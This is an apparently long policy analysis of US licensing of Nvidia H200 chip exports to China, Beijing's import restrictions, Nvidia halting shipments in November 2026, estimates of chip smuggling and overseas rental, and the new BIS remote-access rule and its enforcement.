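An allowance of 75,000 H200s is still a lot for one developer. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly six times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 and about 70 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. In McGuire's larger scenario, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would each get 750,000, nearly three times as many as the largest data center had at the end of 2025.

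Comparisons with American data centers go out of date within months. By November 2026 Colossus 2 had the computing power of more than a million H100s, about four times the March figure that IAPS used. CNAS wrote that H200 sales at the full cap would add nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in late 2025, but by Epoch AI's later estimate they would add about half of what OpenAI had.

The H200 was still well suited to training a strong model in 2026, though its age limits how long China would benefit. Some supporters of the sales argue that the chip is too old to matter much. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, notes that Nvidia introduced the H200's Hopper design in 2022 and has since moved on to newer ones. It argues that China would get good American chips, but not the best. The Institute for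 Progress replies that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, and that developers have typically used a chip generation for frontier training for about four years. The H200 itself only became available in 2024.

### Can BIS check who uses the chips?

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the rule in the agency's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He said export controls should change with technology, and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The cap easily meets BIS's aim of keeping China from overtaking the United States, since China can get at most half as many H200s as American users, who also have newer chips. Critics want the largest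 possible lead, so they see any big increase in Chinese compute as a loss.

The two sides also disagree about whether the conditions can keep the chips from China's military. BIS can check some conditions before a chip is exported, such as the chip's performance and the seller's American sales. After delivery, BIS depends largely on the Chinese buyer. IAPS points out that the H200 has no kill switch, and doubts that BIS could detect a company sending model weights over a network inside China. It also argues that a buyer with hundreds of thousands of chips would not fear losing access to more. This is probably too pessimistic, because the licenses allow 75,000 chips at most and developers have to keep buying to keep up. But the threat of losing access can only work if BIS finds out about violations.

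Military use is difficult to detect even when the chips stay where they should be. CNAS suggests requiring technology that verifies a chip's location, which Nvidia has reportedly begun to develop. This could show that someone had moved chips to a military site, but not that the army was renting them over the internet. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to refuse such customers, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. McGuire notes that the US Defense Department has designated Tencent, one of the approved buyers, as a Chinese military company.

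The army can also use the finished models. CNAS cites a study of Chinese military contracts for AI, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won more than one contract were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. According to IAPS, scholars have documented dozens of military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The rule's limit on passing on model weights seems to address this, but some of the most likely buyers of the chips release open models. Read literally, the rule would forbid a cloud provider such as Alibaba to publish the weights of a model trained on its H200s, because anyone could then download them. If BIS enforced that, these buyers would have to stop releasing open models or do without the chips.

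Reporters have found problems that arise before any chip is delivered. On November 7, 2026, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, to assemble H200s into servers. Times of AI's *U.S. Cleared Nvidia H200s for Chinese Firms With Empty Offices* (2026) describes the company's listed Beijing address as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, an investment firm that Commerce blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts told the New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road, and the company did not respond to the newspaper's questions. In September, the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved firm, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

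BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. An Nvidia spokesman said it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. Neither reply explains why BIS approved companies with no visible presence at their addresses. Haste may be one reason, since three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

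The reports weaken the administration's case because BIS could have visited an office or read corporate records before issuing a license, when it had the most power over the sale. They do not show that any H200 reached the armed forces.

### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

How much H200 sales would add depends on whether Nvidia sells chips it already has or makes new ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March 2026. That total of about 950,000 exceeds most estimates of the cap, so Nvidia could reach it without making more.

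The institute found only weak evidence that selling the existing stock to China would deprive American customers, who had largely stopped buying Hopper chips. But they still wanted to rent them, and the median H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. Some American companies might also have bought H200s at the $27,000 offered to Chinese customers, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. Large buyers negotiate their own discounts, so BIS would need Nvidia's private price and order data to know whether they would have.

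The evidence about new production is much stronger. An H200 needs advanced processor manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and a specialized form of packaging, and suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill in 2026. The H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 even use the same memory stacks, six for the H200 and eight for the B200. If suppliers cannot make any more, the trade-off is simple:

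100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks = 75,000 B200s

A B200 is also much faster than an H200. The institute calculates that American users would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. This is an upper limit, because suppliers can usually expand output a little and another input may run short first.

Nvidia's decisions suggest that making H200s leaves less capacity for newer chips. In March 2026, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s and used the capacity for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Later that month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said H200 production was restarting. The 250,000 H200s it had already made could have displaced up to 190,000 B200s, about 5 percent of the reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells. That is a modest loss for American buyers, but it conflicts with a rule that allows no diversion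 of factory capacity.

BIS will struggle to enforce that condition. A company whose order is late can complain, but IAPS notes that chip factories have no reason to reveal how they divide their capacity. The Institute for Progress recommends that BIS ask TSMC and the memory suppliers directly what they would make instead if a Chinese order fell through. Even full enforcement would protect only chips for use in the United States, so allied countries could still lose supply.

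### How firm is the cap?

The 50 percent limit is a licensing policy, so the administration can change it or approve exports above it. Critics worry most that the administration will apply the same formula to newer chips. McGuire calculates that a cap of half the American sales of the GB300, a Blackwell product, could allow 2.5 million into China in 2027. He estimates this would increase the compute China installs that year by over 1,000 percent. If each GB300 is counted as one B300, these chips would equal more than six million H100s, over twice the computing power that ChinaTalk found Chinese companies using from all sources.

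## What happened when Washington allowed chip sales in 2025 and 2026?

Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China in July 2025 and the H200 that December, but both times Beijing kept most of the chips out. H20 sales never recovered from the American ban of April 2025. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and similar chips in one quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them. Those sales probably amounted to about 90,000 chips, or a tenth of what the American cap allowed.

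### The H20

Until April 2025 the H20 was Nvidia's main AI chip for China. *Ball game's over* (2026), a Brookings commentary, puts Nvidia's 2024 revenue from the chip at $12 billion to $15 billion. Demand rose again in early 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's new models. Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s, or roughly 300,000 a quarter, by the time the administration stopped the sales.

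Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. Three months later the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would grant licenses. President Trump defended the decision in August by calling the H20 "obsolete", and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales.

Chinese officials then told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter that ended in July 2025. For the next quarter, its finance chief, Colette Kress, put H20 sales at about $50 million and told analysts that large orders had never materialized. Brookings, by contrast, says Nvidia never sold any H20s after the reversal.

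Even if all of that $50 million came from China, it would have bought only about 4,000 chips at around $12,000 each, with the combined processing power of about 600 H100s. The government's 15 percent would have been $7.5 million at most. So the April 2025 ban continued in practice, although Washington had formally dropped it by the summer.

### Ten approved buyers and no deliveries

The decision to allow H200 sales to China came out of talks between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two met in South Korea in October 2025, and Trump said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell chips, according to ABC News. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January BIS wrote the rule that made this possible.

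By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump met Xi again that month. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls had not been a major topic of their meeting, and Trump said China had not bought any H200s "because they chose not to".

Chinese companies were eager to buy the chips, but their government would not let them, according to Brookings. It attributes the refusal partly to what happened with the H20. Chinese developers had built their systems around that chip while it was permitted and then lost access to it, so officials expected Washington to cut off the next one too. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference. China's industry ministry and its economic planning agency did not respond when Reuters asked them about the import limits in November.

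The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. This did little to increase deliveries because the chips also needed Beijing's permission. Kessler gave Congress the first official account of the results on July 14, 2026. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his description also covered Hong Kong and chips equivalent to the H200.

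Kessler had a reason to stress how few chips had shipped, because several committee members thought the policy endangered national security. He gave no figure publicly, and the list of applications he sent to Congress is confidential, but his account matches what Reuters found in May. Approvals continued while deliveries lagged. On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared three more Chinese buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE.

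### What Beijing let in

Beijing started to relax its restrictions that same month. Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report by The Information summarized in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

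That division makes sense, because Chinese companies already had many H20s for inference and had a greater shortage of chips for training. If The Information's report is right, Beijing was trying to relieve that shortage while reserving as much of the market as it could for Chinese chipmakers.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizable deliveries, about 10,000 chips each, in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China was approving the imports one by one. H200 shipments therefore needed case-by-case approval from both Washington and Beijing. James also reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

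James puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company, while The Next Web reported 75,000. At 100,000 each, ten companies could have bought a million chips, which is more than most estimates of the American cap. The lower figure fits the rule better, although BIS may not have expected every company to use its full allowance.

### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. One source said several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in the previous few months. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

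The stockpile fits James's report that companies had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a licensed shipment to a warehouse there counts as an export to China even if Beijing never lets the chips into the mainland. If Kessler's testimony was accurate, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived after mid-July.

A stockpile of this size is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese buyers, 600,000 chips would cost $16.2 billion, almost seven times the $2.4 billion in China sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 25. Companies normally record a sale when the customer takes control of the goods. Perhaps most of the chips still belonged to Nvidia, or the sources overestimated the number. Ownership matters because Beijing could quickly release chips that Chinese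 companies already own, but Nvidia could send its own stock elsewhere.

Chinese companies were probably not quietly using the whole stockpile in Hong Kong. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. That is well above the 286 megawatts Huawei's Horinger campus can support.

Prices on the unofficial market suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Eight chips at the licensed price would cost $216,000, although a server costs more than its chips. If companies had lacked interest in the H200, as Trump's remark in May implied, the price should have fallen when Washington legalized the sales.

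### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia ended the licensed sales on November 17, 2026, while presenting its quarterly results. Kress, by then its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter and was "no longer shipping" them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

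There are several possible reasons. Beijing was blocking large imports, so Nvidia may have seen little point in sending more chips to Hong Kong. The company was also in political trouble. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier after reports about his personal conduct, and lawmakers were asking how Nvidia's chips had reached forbidden buyers. The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export-control compliance.

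Giving up the sales cost Nvidia little. The licensed sales to China made up 2.2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecast $130 billion in total revenue, with no data center computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

Huang returned as chief executive on November 23, but by early December there was no sign that the shipments had resumed. Two days after his return, *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, still described them as stopped. It also cited an editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, which warned against taking his return as a sign that Washington would relax its restrictions.

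EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that in early December Huang was still defending licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence. Opposition was growing in Congress. When Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asking why the government had let Nvidia profit at the expense of national security.

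Washington blocked the trade in April 2025, Beijing began blocking it that summer, and Nvidia stopped it in November 2026. Washington still permitted H200 sales when Nvidia stopped, so the company could try to resume them without waiting for a new rule.

### How much computing power did the permissions add?

At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. The true number is lower if the revenue included complete servers or networking equipment. The deliveries Reuters described suggest a smaller number inside China. If "several" companies means five, they received about 50,000 chips in total. Some of the other chips Nvidia sold may be in Hong Kong.

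The table compares these quantities with what the two governments allowed and what one analyst predicted. The last column is based on ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all sources.

| Quantity | H200s | Share of the 890,000 cap | Increase in compute Chinese companies use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies with 10,000 each | 50,000 | 6% | 2% |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | 89,000 | 10% | 3% |
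| Beijing's reported limit | 200,000 | 22% | 7% |
| Grunewald's forecast for 2026 | 480,000 | 54% | 17% |
| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 67% | 21% |
| Ten American allowances of 75,000 | 750,000 | 84% | 27% |

Under the simple lag model, the 89,000 chips would bring Chinese developers about five days closer to the American frontier, and releasing all the chips in Hong Kong would bring them about a month closer. The legal easing of 2025 and 2026 added far less computing power than Washington had allowed, mainly because a US license is useful only if Beijing lets the buyer import the chips.

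The low sales count against Grunewald's prediction, which was more than five times too high. They don't refute the CNAS and IAPS estimates of what would happen if China bought everything the cap allowed. Critics of the January rule can still argue that it permitted a large increase in Chinese computing power and that Beijing, rather than BIS, prevented that increase. BIS cannot count on Beijing to keep preventing it.

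Brookings was wrong in the other direction when it said in June 2026 that American companies had no share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their dominance. Within months, Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of chips there. Those sales soon stopped and came nowhere near restoring American dominance, but they show that Beijing's policy was more flexible than a complete ban.

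The H200 sales also provided more computing power than their revenue suggests. The 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought before the ban together had the processing power of about 224,000 H100s. In a single quarter, Nvidia sold H200s with about 40 percent as much processing power, for less than a fifth of what it had earned from H20s in 2024 alone. Two more quarters at that rate would have taken the H200s past the H20s in total processing power.

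Legal imports could still grow without any further easing. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export limits. The cards had a combined list price of over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's quarterly H200 sales to China. A card that needs no license must have a TPP below 4,800, or about 0.3 of an H100, so three million could equal up to 900,000 H100s. Their slower memory would make them less useful for AI than that many H100s, and it is unclear how many Nvidia will deliver or Beijing will let in. The order is large enough that license counts alone could badly understate what China is buying.

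### What unrestricted sales would have done

The record can't show how much Chinese companies would have bought if both governments had let them. Beijing restricted H20 purchases soon after Washington lifted its ban on the chip, and it restricted H200 purchases from the start.

The closest case is the H20 before April 2025, when Washington required no license. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of these weakened chips in a little over a year. The H200 was stronger and compute was severely short in 2026, so they might have used the whole H200 cap, as the unofficial prices also suggest. But by then they had more Chinese chips to choose from and had seen Washington cut off a product they relied on, so some would probably have limited their orders even without instructions from Beijing.

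How long Beijing's restrictions will last is also uncertain. Officials blocked all deliveries in May but had allowed some by August. They could admit more H200s if Chinese factories fall behind demand, or fewer if Huawei can supply enough chips for training. Forecasting how many chips a future license would add therefore requires predicting Chinese import policy, which Beijing can change without publishing a rule.

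## Do smuggling and overseas rental undo the controls?

Smuggling and overseas rental have greatly weakened the controls but have not undone them. By the best available estimates, Chinese companies have obtained about 1.7 million H100-equivalents through these two routes, roughly three times what they have imported legally. Without the two routes, they would have less than half the compute they use now. In the simple lag model, with the illustrative values for g and h, losing both would put Chinese developers about four months further behind. But even with both routes open, the leading Chinese developers had only about a tenth as much compute as their American rivals.

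### Two routes that can start with the same sale

Diverted chips end up in China, while rented chips stay abroad and Chinese customers use them over the internet. A chipmaker that sells servers to a data center company in Malaysia may not be able to tell, at the time of sale, whether the company will rent them to a Chinese customer or ship them to China. Renting them was mostly legal until November 2026, but shipping them to China without a license was a crime.

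Renting chips was also less restricted than buying them. King points out that Chinese companies could get licenses for at most 75,000 H200s each and could not buy Blackwell chips at all, but could rent as many of either as providers would supply. As far as King knows, cloud companies did not tell the US government how much they rented to Chinese customers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, had called it a loophole that China had exploited for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Huang's account fits the law better, because BIS had twice advised that renting out computing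 power was not an export. He also said there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. That is roughly true for a company training a model, but the difference matters to a government that may later want to cut off the company's access.

### How much have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. Most of the smuggled compute arrived in 2025, when smuggling roughly tripled from the year before.

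Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. On the diversion side, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had discovered:

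**total smuggled = reported chips that really reached China / share of smuggling detected**

To estimate smuggling from resales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's unofficial chip market by the number of chips each one handles. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scaled up the result to include the rest.

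| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The weakest input is the share of smuggling detected. Epoch AI's median is 25 percent, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for this input, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. Working backward from the diversion median, about 130,000 H100-equivalents of the reported chips really reached China. Different detection rates would then give very different totals:

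| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 million |
| 25 percent | 530,000 |
| 50 percent | 265,000 |
| 80 percent | 165,000 |

The diversion estimate also depends on two cases for about nine-tenths of the alleged compute. In one, the Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth arrived, but other passages suggest that at least half did, so Epoch AI counted between half and all of the servers. Its range for the other case, Megaspeed, starts at zero.

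The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which cancels some of the error if the methods are wrong in different directions. But both methods rely on some of the same cases and news reports, so they may be wrong in the same direction. The low end of the combined range is higher than the low end of either method's own range. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, although its diversion method gives a 5 percent chance that the total is below 180,000.

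ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 is not much of an independent check on Epoch AI's, because both groups built on CNAS's earlier work. They disagree mainly about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI counts 23 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more computing power, because it thinks Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

### Megaspeed and the limits of relying on sellers

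Smuggling and overseas rental can be hard to tell apart, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows. It spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips for its data centers in Southeast Asia and rented out the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US officials suspect it also passed chips on to China.

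The best public evidence is a gap between two counts of Megaspeed's Nvidia processors. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s. They could have gone to China, but some might have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia had not counted. The larger figures in later reports measure other things. Rogelberg writes that Megaspeed is suspected of funneling at least $7.5 billion worth of chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

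Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang was one subject of the December 3 hearing. The relationship matters for enforcement because BIS relies on sellers to check their customers, and a personal tie could make a seller less willing to ask questions. Jensen Huang testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News. Newsweek reported that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Both of his statements could be true, because a seller can follow the rules and still not know where its chips end up. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records, which may show what the company knew about Megaspeed and when.

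The government was also slow to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department and others had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed, but that the Commerce Department had stood in the way.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its remote-access rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. It controls rentals indirectly, by requiring a license to send chips to a data center that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter has to work through several questions:

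1. **Does the shipment contain controlled AI chips or computers?** The rule covers the advanced chips that already need a license for China, and servers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
2. **Who will use the computing power?** The rule applies if the user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This is the same parent-company test that already applies to chip sales, and it also covers users who get access through an intermediary.
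3. **How much will such users get?** The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. One H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this is roughly 760 H200s.
4. **Is the data center linked to others?** Sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system count together toward the threshold.
5. **Does the exporter know?** The requirement applies if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data center will be used this way. Exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including who owns them.

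If the answers point to a large rental by a Chinese company, the exporter needs a license, which BIS will consider case by case. The same requirement applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so many existing rentals could still have been running in early December. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to cloud companies because they need new chips to stay competitive.

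The rule separately requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a country-based license, but it still needs a license for large rentals to Chinese customers.

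BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it could take effect before public comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centers.

### What could a customer do below the threshold?

A threshold of 760 H200s is low enough to block frontier training but still allows companies to train smaller models. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, which would take 760 chips with the same processor about five months. A run the size of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 would take them more than four years.

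Inference is harder to limit this way because, unlike a training run, it doesn't need all its chips in one place or closely connected. A company can answer users' questions from many separate data centers. The threshold applies to each data center or linked group, so ordinary small rentals from unconnected providers would not count together. But because each rental would be small, a large company would have to deal with many providers.

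The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show on social media or which products to show in online stores. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a lot for ByteDance, which rents many chips abroad and runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. BIS will have to find out whether a cluster is used to recommend videos or to train a frontier model, even though both can run on the same chips.

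Data centers in the United States are outside the rule because the chips in them are never exported. About 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips comes from such sites, according to the December study by Pilz and Khan. They attribute most of this to ByteDance, which they expect to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's US business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent, rather than Chinese AI developers.

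Washington has little reason to worry most about chips rented out in the United States, because it can monitor and shut off those rentals more easily than any others. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has suggested that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries for this reason. But if BIS blocks rentals abroad and still allows them in the United States, more Chinese demand may move to American data centers.

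SemiAnalysis apparently doesn't expect overseas rental to end. About two weeks after the rule came out, it forecast that the largest Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029. Some of that growth may involve uses the rule exempts or chips it doesn't cover.

### Are these routes worse than licensed sales?

Smuggling is the worst of the three routes for a government that wants to limit China's computing power. Nobody applies for permission or accepts any conditions, the smuggled chips include Blackwells that the US has refused to license, and the government can't get the chips back.

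| | Licensed H200 sales | Smuggling | Rental abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated amount (H100-equivalents) | About 89,000 in one quarter of 2026 | 660,000 by the end of 2025 | About 1 million |
| Best chips available | H200 | Blackwell | Blackwell |
| Where the chips are | China, including Hong Kong | China | Other countries |
| Can Washington withdraw the compute? | No | No | Yes, if the provider obeys |
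| What Washington can learn in advance | Buyer and quantity | Very little | Little before November 2026 |

Renting out a chip poses less risk than selling the same chip, because the provider can cut off the customer's access. This prevents further training and inference on it, but does not take back a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

Before November 2026, Washington set strict conditions on licensed sales, including a cap and the exclusion of Blackwells, but almost none on rentals, which had no cap. As a result, Chinese companies gained far more compute from renting than from licensed sales. The new rule treats sales and rentals more consistently, since both now depend on case-by-case licenses. A future administration could therefore reopen large-scale rentals by approving applications, without changing the rule.

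Licensed sales might also reduce smuggling by giving buyers a legal alternative, and there is some evidence for this. Smuggling surged while the H20 was banned in the spring of 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China in about three months of that period. According to Epoch AI, demand on the unofficial market seemed to fall after Washington lifted the ban. But an H200 is a poor substitute for a Blackwell, so legal H200s would probably replace only part of the trade. They would also add to China's total computing power unless each one replaced a smuggled chip of similar power.

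### Can BIS enforce the rules?

BIS usually learns about diversion after the chips have shipped. Epoch AI points out that detection is easier than interception, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. A detection rate of 25 percent therefore doesn't mean the authorities stop a quarter of the chips. Late detection may help deter future smugglers, but it doesn't keep the chips already shipped out of China.

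Smuggled servers sell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the gross profit is 50 to 100 percent of that price. If smugglers have a 25 percent chance of getting caught, a fine would have to be roughly two to four times the manufacturer's price to wipe out the average profit. Prison sentences and the loss of future supplies add to the deterrent, and the smugglers' own costs reduce the profit. By comparison, the $324 million in penalties that BIS imposed for all export violations in 2025 was about an eighth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone.

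BIS hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026, which should help, but the November rule gives them much more to check. They will have to trace the owners of cloud customers in any country, measure how much computing power those customers use and decide whether the exemption for recommender systems applies. Much of the work will fall to exporters and data centers. Nvidia has already warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

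The Commerce Department may also not want to enforce the rule strictly. BIS normally drafts chip rules itself, but it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written this one. McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". He is a longtime critic of the department's looser policies and is inferring its motives from a press release, although Bessent's complaints also suggest it was reluctant. Any reluctance would matter because BIS will still handle the license applications and decide how many exceptions to make.

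Washington can also pressure other governments. BIS says it may impose import restrictions, more license requirements or a lower trade status on countries that tolerate evasion. This could work on Malaysia or Thailand, which want American chips for their own data centers. But Pilz told Rogelberg that smuggling would probably shift toward Japan, Taiwan and Europe as the five countries become harder to smuggle through.

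### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Technology could tell BIS that a chip has gone missing before an informant or journalist does. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which has to answer with a cryptographic signature. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, so the time it takes to answer limits how far away the chip can be:

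**maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light / 2**

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers away. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than light, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer. A slow response is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. The method also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret.

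The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted, but it leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and location signals as options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said the representatives never put it in writing.

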